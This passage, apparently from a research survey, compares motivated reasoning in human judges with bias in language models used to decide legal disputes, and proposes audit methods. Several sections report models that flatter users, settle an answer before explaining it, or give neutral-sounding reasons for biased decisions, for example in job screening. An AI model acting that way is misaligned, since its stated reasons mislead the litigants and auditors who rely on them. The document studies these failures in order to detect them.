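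Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, the range was 63 percent to over 90 percent. These were hard cases in which a good argument ought to matter, but a party with a weak advocate would have reason to worry about the higher figures.

A low score can mean that a model decides cases independently or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had one of the lowest scores with minimal reasoning. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its usual answer, it changed its answer 82 percent of the time. It also reversed its decision in 58 percent of trials when they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. It was probably closer to guessing than to deciding independently.

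Across the judge models, swapping the order changed between 11 and 58 percent of results. Some of those changes may be random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its higher reasoning setting gave its most common answer 92 percent of the time, so two identical runs could differ in as many as 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15 percent of cases. Swapping the order changed only 11 percent of its results, which random variation could explain entirely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same setting, gave its most common answer 97 percent of the time, so identical runs should differ in at most 6 percent of cases, but swapping the order changed 18 percent. That looks more like a real effect, though a model may be less certain once it has read good arguments on both sides. Rerunning the same file in its original order would give a better comparison.

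Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates judge 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The model judges may therefore respond to qualities that lawyers don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so two other lawyers might have given different rankings.

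Persuadability differs from motivated reasoning because a persuadable model follows the better argument whichever party it helps. An auditor could use the same set-up to look for a preference by measuring how much a good advocate helps each side. Suppose landlords and tenants each win half the time with equally good advocates. If a stronger advocate raises the landlords' share to 70 percent but the tenants' share only to 55, the model is giving good arguments more weight when they come from landlords.

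### Summaries written for one side

The facts a model weighs have to be selected first, often by another model. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor or attorney, or in no particular role. Other models then listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and checked which ones appeared in the summary.

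Their measure of bias is the share of favourable facts that the summary includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. If a decision contains ten facts that help the defendant and ten that hurt, and the summary includes eight of the helpful facts and five of the harmful ones, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Summaries for attorneys were more selective about facts than those for neutral roles. The summaries tended to favour the assigned role even with instructions to be balanced.

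This is weak evidence of motivated reasoning in the models, because the prompts for attorneys told them to set out the arguments and facts that supported their client. A preliminary check also found only modest differences. Another model compared each summary with one from a Swiss law blog and scored its omissions from 0 to 10. Summaries for judges averaged about 6.5, and those for defence attorneys about 7.0. The clearer danger is that a machine adjudicator is given a summary written for one side. An agency whose own lawyers prepare the summaries could tilt its decisions without altering the adjudicator.

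The same measure could test the adjudicator. An auditor would ask it to summarise both versions of a matched pair before deciding the case. If it leaves out more of the facts that favour the landlord when the file describes the landlord as unpleasant, the bias has entered before any legal argument begins. This use is a proposal, since Cho and colleagues varied the model's role, not a party's character.

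### Re-rating and symmetry tests for a model

The re-rating experiment should transfer easily to language models, though this too is a proposal. The model would rate each argument on its own in fresh sessions, without knowing about the case. In another session, it would decide the case and then rate the arguments again. The unrelated tasks that Engel and Rahal gave their students would be unnecessary, because a new session contains no memory of the earlier ratings. In a control session, the model would read the full case and rate the arguments without deciding. The auditor would repeat every session many times and subtract the control's C from the C of the sessions in which the model decided the case.

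An auditor can also change a model's decision after the fact, which is difficult to do with people. If the model ruled for the tenant, the auditor edits the conversation so that it appears to have ruled for the landlord, then asks it to rate the arguments. If the ratings now favour the landlord, the model is fitting its assessment of the arguments to the result shown in the conversation. Its explanation after a ruling would then be poor evidence of how it reached that ruling.

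A model may respond to a request for new ratings as if the user disapproved, and lower its ratings of the winning arguments, which would hide a coherence shift. When Suttle and Lillis showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its usual answer in a fresh session, it changed that answer in 11 percent of trials. When the conversation also contained its earlier answer, it changed in 55 percent. They attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The auditor should therefore word the follow-up question carefully and announce at the start of the session that ratings will follow the decision.

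The auditor would look for motivated reasoning by running the test on both versions of a matched pair. In the translator's dispute, the landlord's bad character has no bearing on whether the landlord could have foreseen the lost commission. If the model rates the foreseeability argument higher when the landlord is unpleasant, it is giving the argument more weight because of whom it helps. The auditor would then compare the ratings for the other arguments to see whether the bias also affects causation and the statute.

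A symmetry test for a model would use pairs of mirrored cases. In one, a tenant relies on the plain words of a lease to escape a fee that the landlord says the parties obviously intended. In the other, a landlord relies on equally plain words to refuse a repair that the tenant says the parties obviously intended. The auditor would write many such pairs for each doctrine and compare how often the model accepts the same argument from tenants and from landlords.

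Mirrored cases are harder to write than matched pairs, because swapping the parties can change the law. For example, a court may read an unclear lease against the landlord who drafted it, so a model that treats the two sides differently may be right. Lawyers who don't know the model's answers should check each pair for such rules. The auditor could also include pairs in which two companies of similar size drafted the contract together. If the model applies the plain-meaning rule evenly to the companies but unevenly to landlords and tenants, and no rule of tenancy law explains the difference, the auditor has found that the model applies the rule according to who benefits.

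## Traces in citations and wording

Experiments on judges are small because they need judges willing to decide an invented case. Published opinions are a much larger record. They show which precedents a judge relied on and how the judge defended the result, so researchers have searched the citations and wording for signs of politics.

### Whom judges cite

Choi and Gulati (2008), in *Trading Votes for Reasoning*, studied citations by 98 federal appeals judges in opinions from 1998 and 1999. They counted only citations to judges in other circuits, the mostly regional divisions of these courts. Judges must follow their own circuit's precedents but can choose freely among those from elsewhere, so their preferences can influence those citations more. This restriction left 2,514 majority opinions.

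A judge may cite mostly Republican appointees because they wrote most of the earlier opinions available. Choi and Gulati therefore compared the share of citations that went to judges of the other party with those judges' share of the available opinions. They also separated out politically prominent subjects, such as civil rights and free speech, which they identified by counting mentions in front-page *New York Times* articles about the Supreme Court.

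| Opinions | Number | Citations to the other party's judges | Those judges' share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less prominent subjects | 1,837 | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| Prominent subjects | 677 | 39.8% | 43.9% |
| Prominent, one-party panel | 190 | 35.3% | 37.0% |
| Prominent, mixed panel | 474 | 41.7% | 46.8% |

Judges avoided the other party's precedents only on prominent subjects, and this avoidance was clearest on mixed panels. This is surprising, because earlier studies had found that judges on mixed panels vote more moderately. Choi and Gulati suggest that judges compromise on the outcome in exchange for a less visible concession on the opinion's reasoning. Two Republican appointees might let an employee win a discrimination claim so that their Democratic colleague does not dissent, then write the opinion on narrow grounds that will help employers in later cases.

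They did not measure votes in their own sample, so the trade is a conjecture. The evidence for a contrast between panels is also weak. The gap is 5.1 points on mixed panels and 1.7 on one-party panels, but judging by the published significance levels, a difference that large between the gaps would arise by chance about one time in four.

Lu and Chen compare their work on citations with a study by Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon (2016), who looked at precedents that bind every panel equally. Niblett and Yoon collected 591,936 citations to the Supreme Court from 127,668 unanimous appeals decisions between 1971 and 2007. All-Republican panels leaned towards the most conservative precedents and all-Democratic panels towards the most liberal ones.

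A judge can also cite a precedent to reject it. Benjamin, Kim and Quinn (2024), in *Partisan Panel Composition and Reliance on Earlier Opinions in the Circuit Courts*, used records from 1974 to 2017 of how later opinions treated earlier ones. They found that party influences which opinions panels follow, and that this influence has grown, particularly on ideologically charged subjects. A summary of related research on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that the partisan gap also appears among judges who all served through the same long period, so the retirement of moderate judges does not fully explain the growth.

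Citation gaps may reflect the voting gaps that Cohen and others found. A panel that rules for an employee needs precedents in which employees won, and if Democratic appointees wrote more of those, the panel will cite more Democratic appointees. To show that politics influenced the choice of precedents, apart from its influence on votes, a researcher would have to compare panels that reached the same result in similar cases.

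### Guessing the party from the opinion

Lu and Chen tested whether a computer could work out from an opinion which party's president had appointed its author. They used 318,474 signed opinions that the federal appeals courts published between 1891 and 2013.

To study wording, they replaced the names of people and places with "PERSON" and "LOCATION", so that the models could not identify the author from a name. They kept the first 512 words of each opinion, the most their language models could read. Then they trained three small models as classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, and averaged their predictions.

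To study citations, the researchers built a network linking each opinion to the earlier appeals-court opinions it cites. A program took random walks through the network and described each opinion with 300 numbers, giving similar numbers to opinions with similar neighbours. A second set of classifiers learned to predict party from those numbers.

An opinion's score is the probability that the classifier gives to the author's actual party. For example, if that probability is 70 percent for a Democratic appointee, the opinion scores 0.7 when a Democratic appointee wrote it and 0.3 when a Republican appointee did. A classifier without useful information would average about 0.5. When Lu and Chen repeated the training with randomly shuffled party labels, the average was close to 0.5.

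With the real labels, the average score for wording was always above 0.5 and rose towards 0.8 after 1950. The score for citations was lower and fairly steady. Lu and Chen report that, on opinions not used in training, the classifiers identified the right party about 70 percent of the time from wording and about 59 percent from citations. They suggest that judges have more freedom in how they phrase an argument than in which authorities they cite.

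### Why a predictable party is not a motive

Lu and Chen treat this predictability as a measure of motivated reasoning. They argue that random assignment gives judges of both parties similar cases, and that lawyers supply all of them with the relevant precedents. Judges also have a duty not to be swayed by partisan interests. Lu and Chen reason that if every judge obeyed it, nobody could guess their party better than chance, and the score would be 0.5.

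The last step does not follow, because presidents often choose judges for their legal philosophy. Suppose a Republican appointee opens every opinion with the text of the statute, even when the text helps the side she wants to lose. A classifier could identify her party every time, even though she never adjusts her reasoning to favor a side. The score does not measure whom her arguments helped, so it cannot be used to distinguish her from a motivated reasoner.

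The outcome of a case may also reveal the judges' political party. In Cohen's data, the weaker side won seven percentage points more often before all-Democratic panels than before all-Republican ones, so someone who knew only whether the weaker side had won could tell these panels apart 53.5 percent of the time. That is far below the 70 percent for wording, but it could account for a good part of the 59 percent for citations.

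Classifiers can also learn a judge's personal style. Lu and Chen divided opinions at random between training and testing, and do not mention keeping any judge's opinions entirely out of training. A classifier could therefore learn to link a judge's favourite phrases to that judge's party. The shuffled labels would reveal this only if each judge was assigned the same random party in all their opinions, and Lu and Chen's description does not make clear whether this was the case.

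Shuffling cannot detect whether a classifier is picking up an opinion's date instead of the judge's party. Legal language changes over time, and so does the balance of parties on the bench. If Democratic appointees wrote 75 percent of the opinions in some decade, a classifier that recognised the decade from its vocabulary and always guessed "Democrat" would be right 75 percent of the time. Shuffling makes the parties equal in every decade, which removes the pattern the classifier used. In one of Lu and Chen's own analyses, a model built mainly on the court, the year and the legal subject explains about a third of the variation in the wording score. Part of that variation may be real change in partisanship, but it shows how much the score depends on when and where a judge wrote.

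Lu and Chen also find opinions far more partisan than speeches in Congress, where an earlier study's measure ranged only from 0.50 to 0.515. But that study measured how well one could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase, while Lu and Chen's classifier had 512 words, which provide much more evidence. Those 512 words may also contain little reasoning, since American opinions usually open with the facts and history of the case.

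### When a colleague is watching

A judge's style and philosophy should not depend on who else is on the panel, so if opinions look less partisan on mixed panels, something more flexible may be shaping them. Lu and Chen found that the score was 0.032 lower for wording and 0.038 lower for citations on mixed panels than on one-party panels, while the chance that a judge dissented was 0.006 higher. They conclude that judges under scrutiny tone down their reasoning but still disagree in their votes.

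This would matter a lot to an auditor, because reasons could become more neutral without the results becoming fairer. But the extra dissents are weak evidence for it. Judges who mostly agree have little to dissent from, so dissents should rise on mixed panels even if nobody's views change.

The lower scores on mixed panels may reflect who writes the opinions rather than a change in how anyone writes. Suppose a court has eight Republican and four Democratic appointees, and a classifier can identify only the court and the decade. It gives every opinion a two-thirds chance of coming from a Republican appointee, so Republican authors score 0.67 and Democratic authors 0.33. If the court draws panels at random, 56 of the 60 possible one-party panels are all-Republican, and opinions from one-party panels average 0.64. Mixed panels include many more Democratic authors and average 0.52, which is 0.12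 lower even though every judge writes the same way on both kinds of panel.

Lu and Chen compared opinions from the same court and year, but this problem remains because mixed and one-party panels have different authors within each year. Comparing each judge's opinions across the two kinds of panel would remove it.

Elections offer a cleaner comparison, since much the same judges write in every quarter. The wording score was about 0.01 lower in the months before midterm elections than at the start of the presidential cycle. It did not fall before presidential elections, which attract more attention. Lu and Chen suggest that presidential campaigns stir up partisan feeling and cancel the effect of scrutiny, but their explanation is hard to test because it allows for either result.

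They also examined judges on a president's shortlist for the Supreme Court. These judges' citations became more partisan by 0.017 during a vacancy, while their wording and votes showed no clear change. Judges hoping for promotion have a reason to signal loyalty, so some partisan citation may be deliberate strategy rather than motivated reasoning.

In Choi and Gulati's account, judges on mixed panels vote moderately but cite along partisan lines, which is nearly the reverse of Lu and Chen's account. Both could be right, since Choi and Gulati cover discretionary citations on prominent subjects over two years, while Lu and Chen cover all subjects over more than a century. In either case, the reasons and the votes do not vary together, so an auditor cannot use one as a substitute for the other.

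### Recovering a judge's philosophy

Researchers need to measure legal philosophy before they can separate it from politics. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues wrote fourteen questions about an opinion's approach, such as whether it follows a law's text or its purpose. Three people with legal training answered the questions for 220 Supreme Court opinions, half of them dissents. Pairs of annotators agreed 69 percent of the time on average, and leading language models agreed with the annotators nearly as often.

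The annotators agreed at least 76 percent of the time about text versus purpose and about strict rules versus practical consequences, but only 53 percent of the time about whether an opinion favoured a conservative or a liberal view of government. Method was easier to identify in the opinions than politics, so method is a plausible source of the signal in Lu and Chen's study.

Zheng and colleagues then had models build a profile of each justice from earlier opinions and predict that justice's answer in another case, without seeing the justice's name. Every case appeared twice, once for the author of the majority opinion and once for the dissenter. Without a profile the two versions were identical, so a model could get only half of them right. With profiles, ten models averaged 62 percent. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 percent. In a version that gave recent opinions more weight, dropping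 the question about conservatism and liberalism reduced the average gain only from 11.9 points to 10.1.

The remaining answers in the profile still hint at ideology, because conservative justices tend to favour the text and liberal ones the purpose. Zheng and colleagues accept that interpretive approach and ideology are hard to separate. The models also seem to have memorised many of the cases. Without a profile, they gave the Court's actual answer 91 percent of the time, whereas always choosing the more common answer would have been right 57 percent of the time. A model that has memorised how the Court split could use the profile only to guess which camp the justice belonged to.

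Still, a profile records how a judge normally reasons, which Lu and Chen's score does not, so researchers could use it to look for departures from that pattern. If a justice follows the text in nine opinions out of ten but turns to the law's purpose whenever the text would help a prisoner, a sincere commitment to textualism does not explain the exceptions well.

### Looking for traces in a model's reasons

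The 0.5 baseline suits a language model better than judges, because the auditor can change the party while keeping the author the same. Suppose a model decides 1,000 tenancy disputes, each in two versions, one with a local tenant and one with a recent immigrant. A classifier reads both sets of reasons for a dispute and guesses which set concerns the immigrant. The same model wrote both sets, so differences in personal style, philosophy or era cannot help the classifier. If the tenant's origin has left no trace in the reasons, the classifier will be right half the time.

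The auditor could train the classifier on 600 disputes and test it on the other 400, keeping both versions of a dispute together. With 400 pairs, chance will usually keep the result within five points of 50 percent. Anything higher needs several controls before it means much:

- The reasons may repeat facts that reveal the tenant's origin, such as a name or a translated receipt. The auditor should delete these, then have the model summarise the same files without deciding them and delete the same facts from the summaries. If a classifier does equally well on the summaries, it is picking up leftover facts.
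- The classifier may be relying on who won. Testing it on disputes where both versions got the same ruling prevents this.
- Any added sentence may change how a model writes, so the auditor again needs control pairs that differ only in the tenant's street.
- The classifier may find patterns in noise. Swapping the labels at random within pairs and retraining many times shows what chance produces, though it cannot detect leaked facts.

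If the classifier still succeeds, the tenant's origin has changed how the model writes, but not necessarily who wins. The auditor should find the passages that reveal the tenant's origin to the classifier. Simpler English in decisions about the immigrant may be harmless, but if the model requires a receipt from the immigrant and accepts the local tenant's word without one, it is applying different standards of proof. This test does not rely on another model's opinion of whether the reasoning looks motivated.

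Finding no trace would not show that the model is unbiased, because it could cite the same lease clause in the same words for both tenants and still rule for the local one more often.

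## Whether giving reasons and following instructions reduce bias

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a result, could not, and changed it. Published opinions cannot show how often this happens, because they leave out the abandoned results. Researchers can test whether writing reasons affects rulings by asking some judges to write reasons before ruling, and asking others to rule first, to give no reasons, or to let somebody else write them. If the rulings come out the same, writing the reasons did not affect them in that experiment.

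To see whether reasons reduce bias, the experimenter also needs a matched pair. Suppose judges who rule directly favour a likeable tenant by 20 percentage points, and judges who write first favour her by 5. Writing has then reduced the bias by 15 points. Measuring this takes many judges, because the estimate combines chance variation from four groups. With n judges in each group and rulings split about evenly, the margin of error on the reduction is

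1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/n) = 1.96/√n.

With 25 judges per group, the margin of error is 39 points. Reducing it to 10 points would require about 385 judges per group, or more than 1,500 in total.

### Writing before ruling

Zhuang Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether Chinese judges rule differently when they write their reasons first. In one case, a man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone. The law required him to pay the victim's losses in full, which he could hardly afford. Every judge had to rule and give reasons, but some wrote the reasons before ruling. Of those, 24 of 37 (65 percent) ordered full payment, compared with 14 of 44 (32 percent) of the judges who ruled first. If writing reasons first had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

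Since all the judges read about the same man, this shows that writing first made them stricter, but not that it made them less biased. To test for bias, Liu gave 145 judges from Zhejiang province a case in which three men robbed a woman. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter. Half of the judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, for which she would face a separate trial.

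| Procedure | Average sentence, money was a bribe (years) | Average sentence, no mention of a bribe (years) | Gap in sentences (years) | Gap in conviction rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 15 points |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 | −3 points |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 14 points |

The bribe clearly affected the sentences of judges who ruled directly. The evidence that writing reduced this effect is weaker, because the reduction was significant only at the 10 percent level. The reduction from waiting fell just short of that level. None of the differences in conviction rates was significant. The bribe may also have been partly relevant, because a judge might doubt that anyone is allowed to use force to recover a bribe.

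A one-minute wait reduced the gap in sentences about as much as writing did, so the benefit may come from thinking for longer. Judges who wrote spent 322 seconds on the case and those who waited spent 284, compared with 206 for those who ruled directly. Both of the slower groups were also less confident in their rulings, which Liu takes as a sign that reflection made them question their first reaction. In a separate case, telling judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions had no detectable effect.

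A procedure that made judges ignore everything would also shrink these gaps, so Liu tested a fact that should affect the sentence. The same judges sentenced a worker who had stolen from colleagues, and half of them read that he had recently left prison for an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The earlier theft added about a year under all three procedures. A useful safeguard should preserve this effect, but the margin of error on the change in the effect between procedures is also about a year, so writing could have weakened this lawful influence as much as it weakened the influence of the bribe.

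The published version of *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) added an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, as judges often do to law clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias. A judge who delegates the writing may never discover that the decision is hard to justify on paper, and may then receive a polished defence of the original reaction.

Liu points out that the American judges in the war crimes appeal wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. This may also explain why they favoured the remorseful defendant despite having to give reasons.

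*Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on cases in which a formal rule leads to an unfair result, rather than cases with irrelevant facts. Katz summarises the result as a shift towards formalism, in which judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow the legal rule instead of their sense of fairness. This agrees with the motorcycle case. The shift is desirable where the rule ought to govern, but it could hurt a litigant whom the law allows a judge to spare. It also doesn't establish that written reasons reduce bias, since a judge can become stricter with both likeable and unlikeable litigants and still favour the likeable ones as much as before.

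### Telling people how to read a rule

Instructions on how to interpret a law may also reduce bias. In Katz's experiments, telling legal practitioners to follow a law's plain meaning substantially reduced the effect of sympathy in the two cases where it swayed them, the delayed flight and the water containers. Support for the sympathetic party exceeded support for the unsympathetic one by 9 percentage points under the plain-meaning instruction, 25 when practitioners looked for the legislature's intention, and 28 when they looked for the best policy. Selecting these two cases might exaggerate the difference, but Katz's preplanned analysis of all four cases also found that the plain-meaning instruction helped.

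The practitioners had to explain each answer briefly after giving it. Only 36 of their 1,316 explanations cited the facts that made a party likeable or unlikeable. The figures above exclude those 36 answers, so they show that sympathy changed rulings even when practitioners did not cite those facts. Most practitioners may not have noticed the influence, though Katz accepts that some may have noticed and not said so.

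Katz found no sign that the plain-meaning instruction works by making the law clearer. People did not rate the text as clearer than the likely intention or the best policy, and their answers under the instruction were, if anything, less predictable. Katz suggests that the instruction narrows attention, so that people looking only at the words have less reason to think about the passenger. The experiment may overstate the method's benefits, because participants received no legislative history and had to guess at intentions and policy. Only 18 of the practitioners had served as judges.

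Language models respond strongly to instructions about whether to decide by law or by fairness. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by fairness, while people balanced the two. Requiring reasons affected people but had little effect on the models, perhaps partly because models that already follow the rule almost every time have little room to become stricter.

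An office that uses AI to decide cases could therefore try telling the model to follow the plain meaning of the text, but the office would have to check that the law permits this. A model told to consider only the words might fail to apply the rule that unclear leases are read against the landlord. It could then treat all tenants alike but decide many of their cases wrongly.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to compare such instructions. The study adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, picked the five on which a panel of five models disagreed most, and designed a test of whether 12 law-inspired instructions would make the panel agree more. Since models can agree and still share a bias, an auditor would also need to run matched pairs under each instruction.

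### Switching a model's reasoning off

Many models let the user turn off the chain of thought or limit its length, so an auditor can give the same model the same files with and without reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses this design on five families of models, because comparing a reasoning model with a different model would mix the effect of reasoning with the effects of their other differences.

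If reasoning affects models the way Liu thinks writing affects judges, turning it on should shrink the gaps within matched pairs. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three open models on predictions about income, reoffending and credit. Reasoning removed some differences between matched people but created new ones, and the models were almost completely confident in the new, unequal answers. An auditor who compared only the total number of unequal pairs could miss both changes.

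*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested four families of models for six cognitive biases, varying the reasoning limit from zero to 8,192 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It also measured how much reasoning the models actually did, since a model need not use its full allowance. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as reasoning increased. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction. Four of the other five leaned the opposite way in every model, so a safeguard designed for human error could make some models' errors worse.

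Other tests have found benefits. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made a small model grade other models' answers more consistently when irrelevant features such as length varied. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced social bias in some model families but not others. Reasoning did not change the models' associations between ordinary words, which suggests that it brings out values that developers emphasised in training. If so, reasoning might help a model treat an immigrant tenant fairly but not an unpleasant landlord, because nobody trained the model to protect unpleasant landlords.

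Removing the reasoning does not solve the problem either. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reasoning increased social bias, but models built to reason performed worse without it. None of these experiments involved legal rulings, so they show only that an auditor cannot assume an effect in either direction.

### Cutting the reasoning short

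Stopping a model's reasoning partway can show at what point it affects the answer, which switching it off entirely cannot. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic interrupted a model's chain of thought and made it answer at once. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns the test into a score. Let p_T be the probability that the model gives its final answer after all T tokens of reasoning, and p_k the probability that it gives the same answer after only the first k. The score is

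CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed from k = 1 to T,

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it is 0 when they are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model ends up 95 percent likely to rule for the tenant. If the probability was 50 percent for the first half of its reasoning and 95 percent from then on, JS is 0.21 for the first half and 0 for the second, and the score is about 0.10. If the probability started at 90 percent and stayed between 90 and 95, the score is at most 0.007, and the ruling hardly depended on the reasoning. But an easy case would give the same low score as a biased one, so the auditor still needs a matched pair.

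Recent results suggest that much of a model's reasoning comes after the answer has settled, a pattern described in the title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models kept most of their accuracy with only the first 75, 50 or 25 percent of their reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut the last segment of the reasoning, which saved 26.8 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8 to 92.6 percent.

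But accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. If cutting the reasoning in 1,000 cases turns 50 right answers wrong and 48 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, but 98 people get a different result. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* found that shorter reasoning corrected some wrong answers. An auditor should therefore count changed rulings file by file and compare them with those that occur when the model repeats the full procedure.

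The later reasoning clearly matters in some tasks, including one close to statutory interpretation. Suppose a rule helps tenants who have paid "some" of their rent. The literal reading covers a tenant who has paid all of it, but in conversation "some" usually implies "not all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that many models use the conversational reading early in their reasoning and drop it later. One model, EXAONE-Deep, used it 61.5 percent of the time after 128 tokens and 17.9 percent at the end. An office that shortened the reasoning to save money could change who qualifies under such a rule.

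A length limit can also distort the test. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked a model about getting to a car wash, and the model often advised walking, without accounting for how the car would get there. Reasoning at first seemed to reduce the error. But of the 35 reasoning runs that gave no answer, 31 had hit the 1,024-token limit while still reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared. An auditor should count unfinished runs separately, not as fair rulings.

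### A person decides and AI writes, or the reverse

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen already use AI to write the reasons for judges' decisions. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025), the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Zheng (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about 50 percent more than the year before, and that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system.

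Liu's experiment on delegation gives reason for concern when a judge chooses a result and has a model write the justification. Liu and Li argue that this may amplify bias by reinforcing what the judge already believed, though their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence. The risk could be greater than with clerks, because a clerk can report being unable to write a convincing opinion for that result, while a model will usually produce a respectable argument. The risk could also be smaller if judges trust a machine's draft less and read it more critically.

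*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on a different use of AI. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with tailored training, the assistant with generic training, or generic training alone. The judges used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting, and the tailored training discouraged them from having it write whole texts. The researchers found little change in religious or gender bias in the wording of opinions. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether the AI changed who won, or what happens when judges hand over the reasoning altogether.

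A court could reduce the risk by having judges write a few sentences of their own reasons before they rule, and use the model only after that. It could also have the model draft the best opinion for each side, so that the judge sees whether the opposite result could be justified just as well. A court could test these proposals by giving judges matched pairs under each arrangement and comparing the gaps, though a test with 25 judges per group would detect only very large effects.

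When AI proposes the ruling and a person writes the reasons, the delegation result does not apply directly, because the writer is not defending their own first reaction. Writing might expose a weak ruling, or the writer might simply find arguments for it. Liu's motorcycle case suggests that a person will check the machine's result better if they write their reasons before seeing it. The American Arbitration Association's procedure partly follows this order, since the arbitrator comments on the analysis before the system drafts an award, but the system still writes that analysis first.

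## Checking a model's stated reasons against what moved it

Reviewers who read the reasons in a model's draft ruling to look for bias could easily miss it, as they would have with the judges in the war crimes appeal, who almost never mentioned the defendant's character. But an auditor can test a model in ways that nobody can test a judge, such as rerunning it on altered files, replacing its reasoning with other text and measuring what happens inside it. These checks work best when the auditor has some idea why the model might lean towards one result.

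### Where a preferred result could come from

A judge who dislikes a landlord may want him to lose. A model can be biased against the landlord without wanting anything, and that bias could come from at least four sources: rewards in training, the prompt, an assigned role and patterns in the training data.

A model may learn to agree with users if the people or automatic graders who rate its answers in training prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference of this kind in three sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Automatic graders can add to the problem. A small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when its grader's instructions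 stressed values such as supportiveness than when the instructions downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect.

The prompt had a larger influence. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models sometimes adopted a client's unverified account and built legal support for it. A machine adjudicator receives accounts from both sides, but an agency that writes the prompt could bias the model by mentioning that the agency's compensation fund is short of money.

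An assigned role can have a similar effect. In the experiment on Swiss court decisions, telling a model to write as the plaintiff's attorney raised the bias score of its summaries by 0.50 compared with giving it no role (Cho and colleagues).

Training data can teach a model which results are common, and can also teach it to reason backwards. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that predicts criminal judgments and learned from explanations written by a "teacher" model that had seen the verdicts. In early experiments, the teacher started from the verdict and justified it. The developers then made the teacher reason forwards from the facts. To test the finished model, lawyers changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The model changed its cited article, charge or sentence in the expected direction 83 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent before this training.

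An auditor can often tell these sources apart by removing the profile, role or hint and running the files again. A lean that remains probably comes from training, but it may not resemble a human preference. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models, and models without an assigned persona did not reproduce the human pattern. An auditor who tests only for known human prejudices could therefore miss whatever sways the model.

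### Finding the factors that reasoning leaves out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job candidates whose files differed only in signs of race or gender. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When the prompt also described a real company and told the model to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates and women. The models' reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions.

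Karvonen and Marks had to choose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalized biases, so that it could also find factors nobody had suspected:

1. **Cluster the cases.** A program sorts the files into ten groups by the similarity of their text and picks three files from each.
2. **Propose factors.** A language model reads those 30 files, but not the tested model's decisions, and lists features that might sway a decision.
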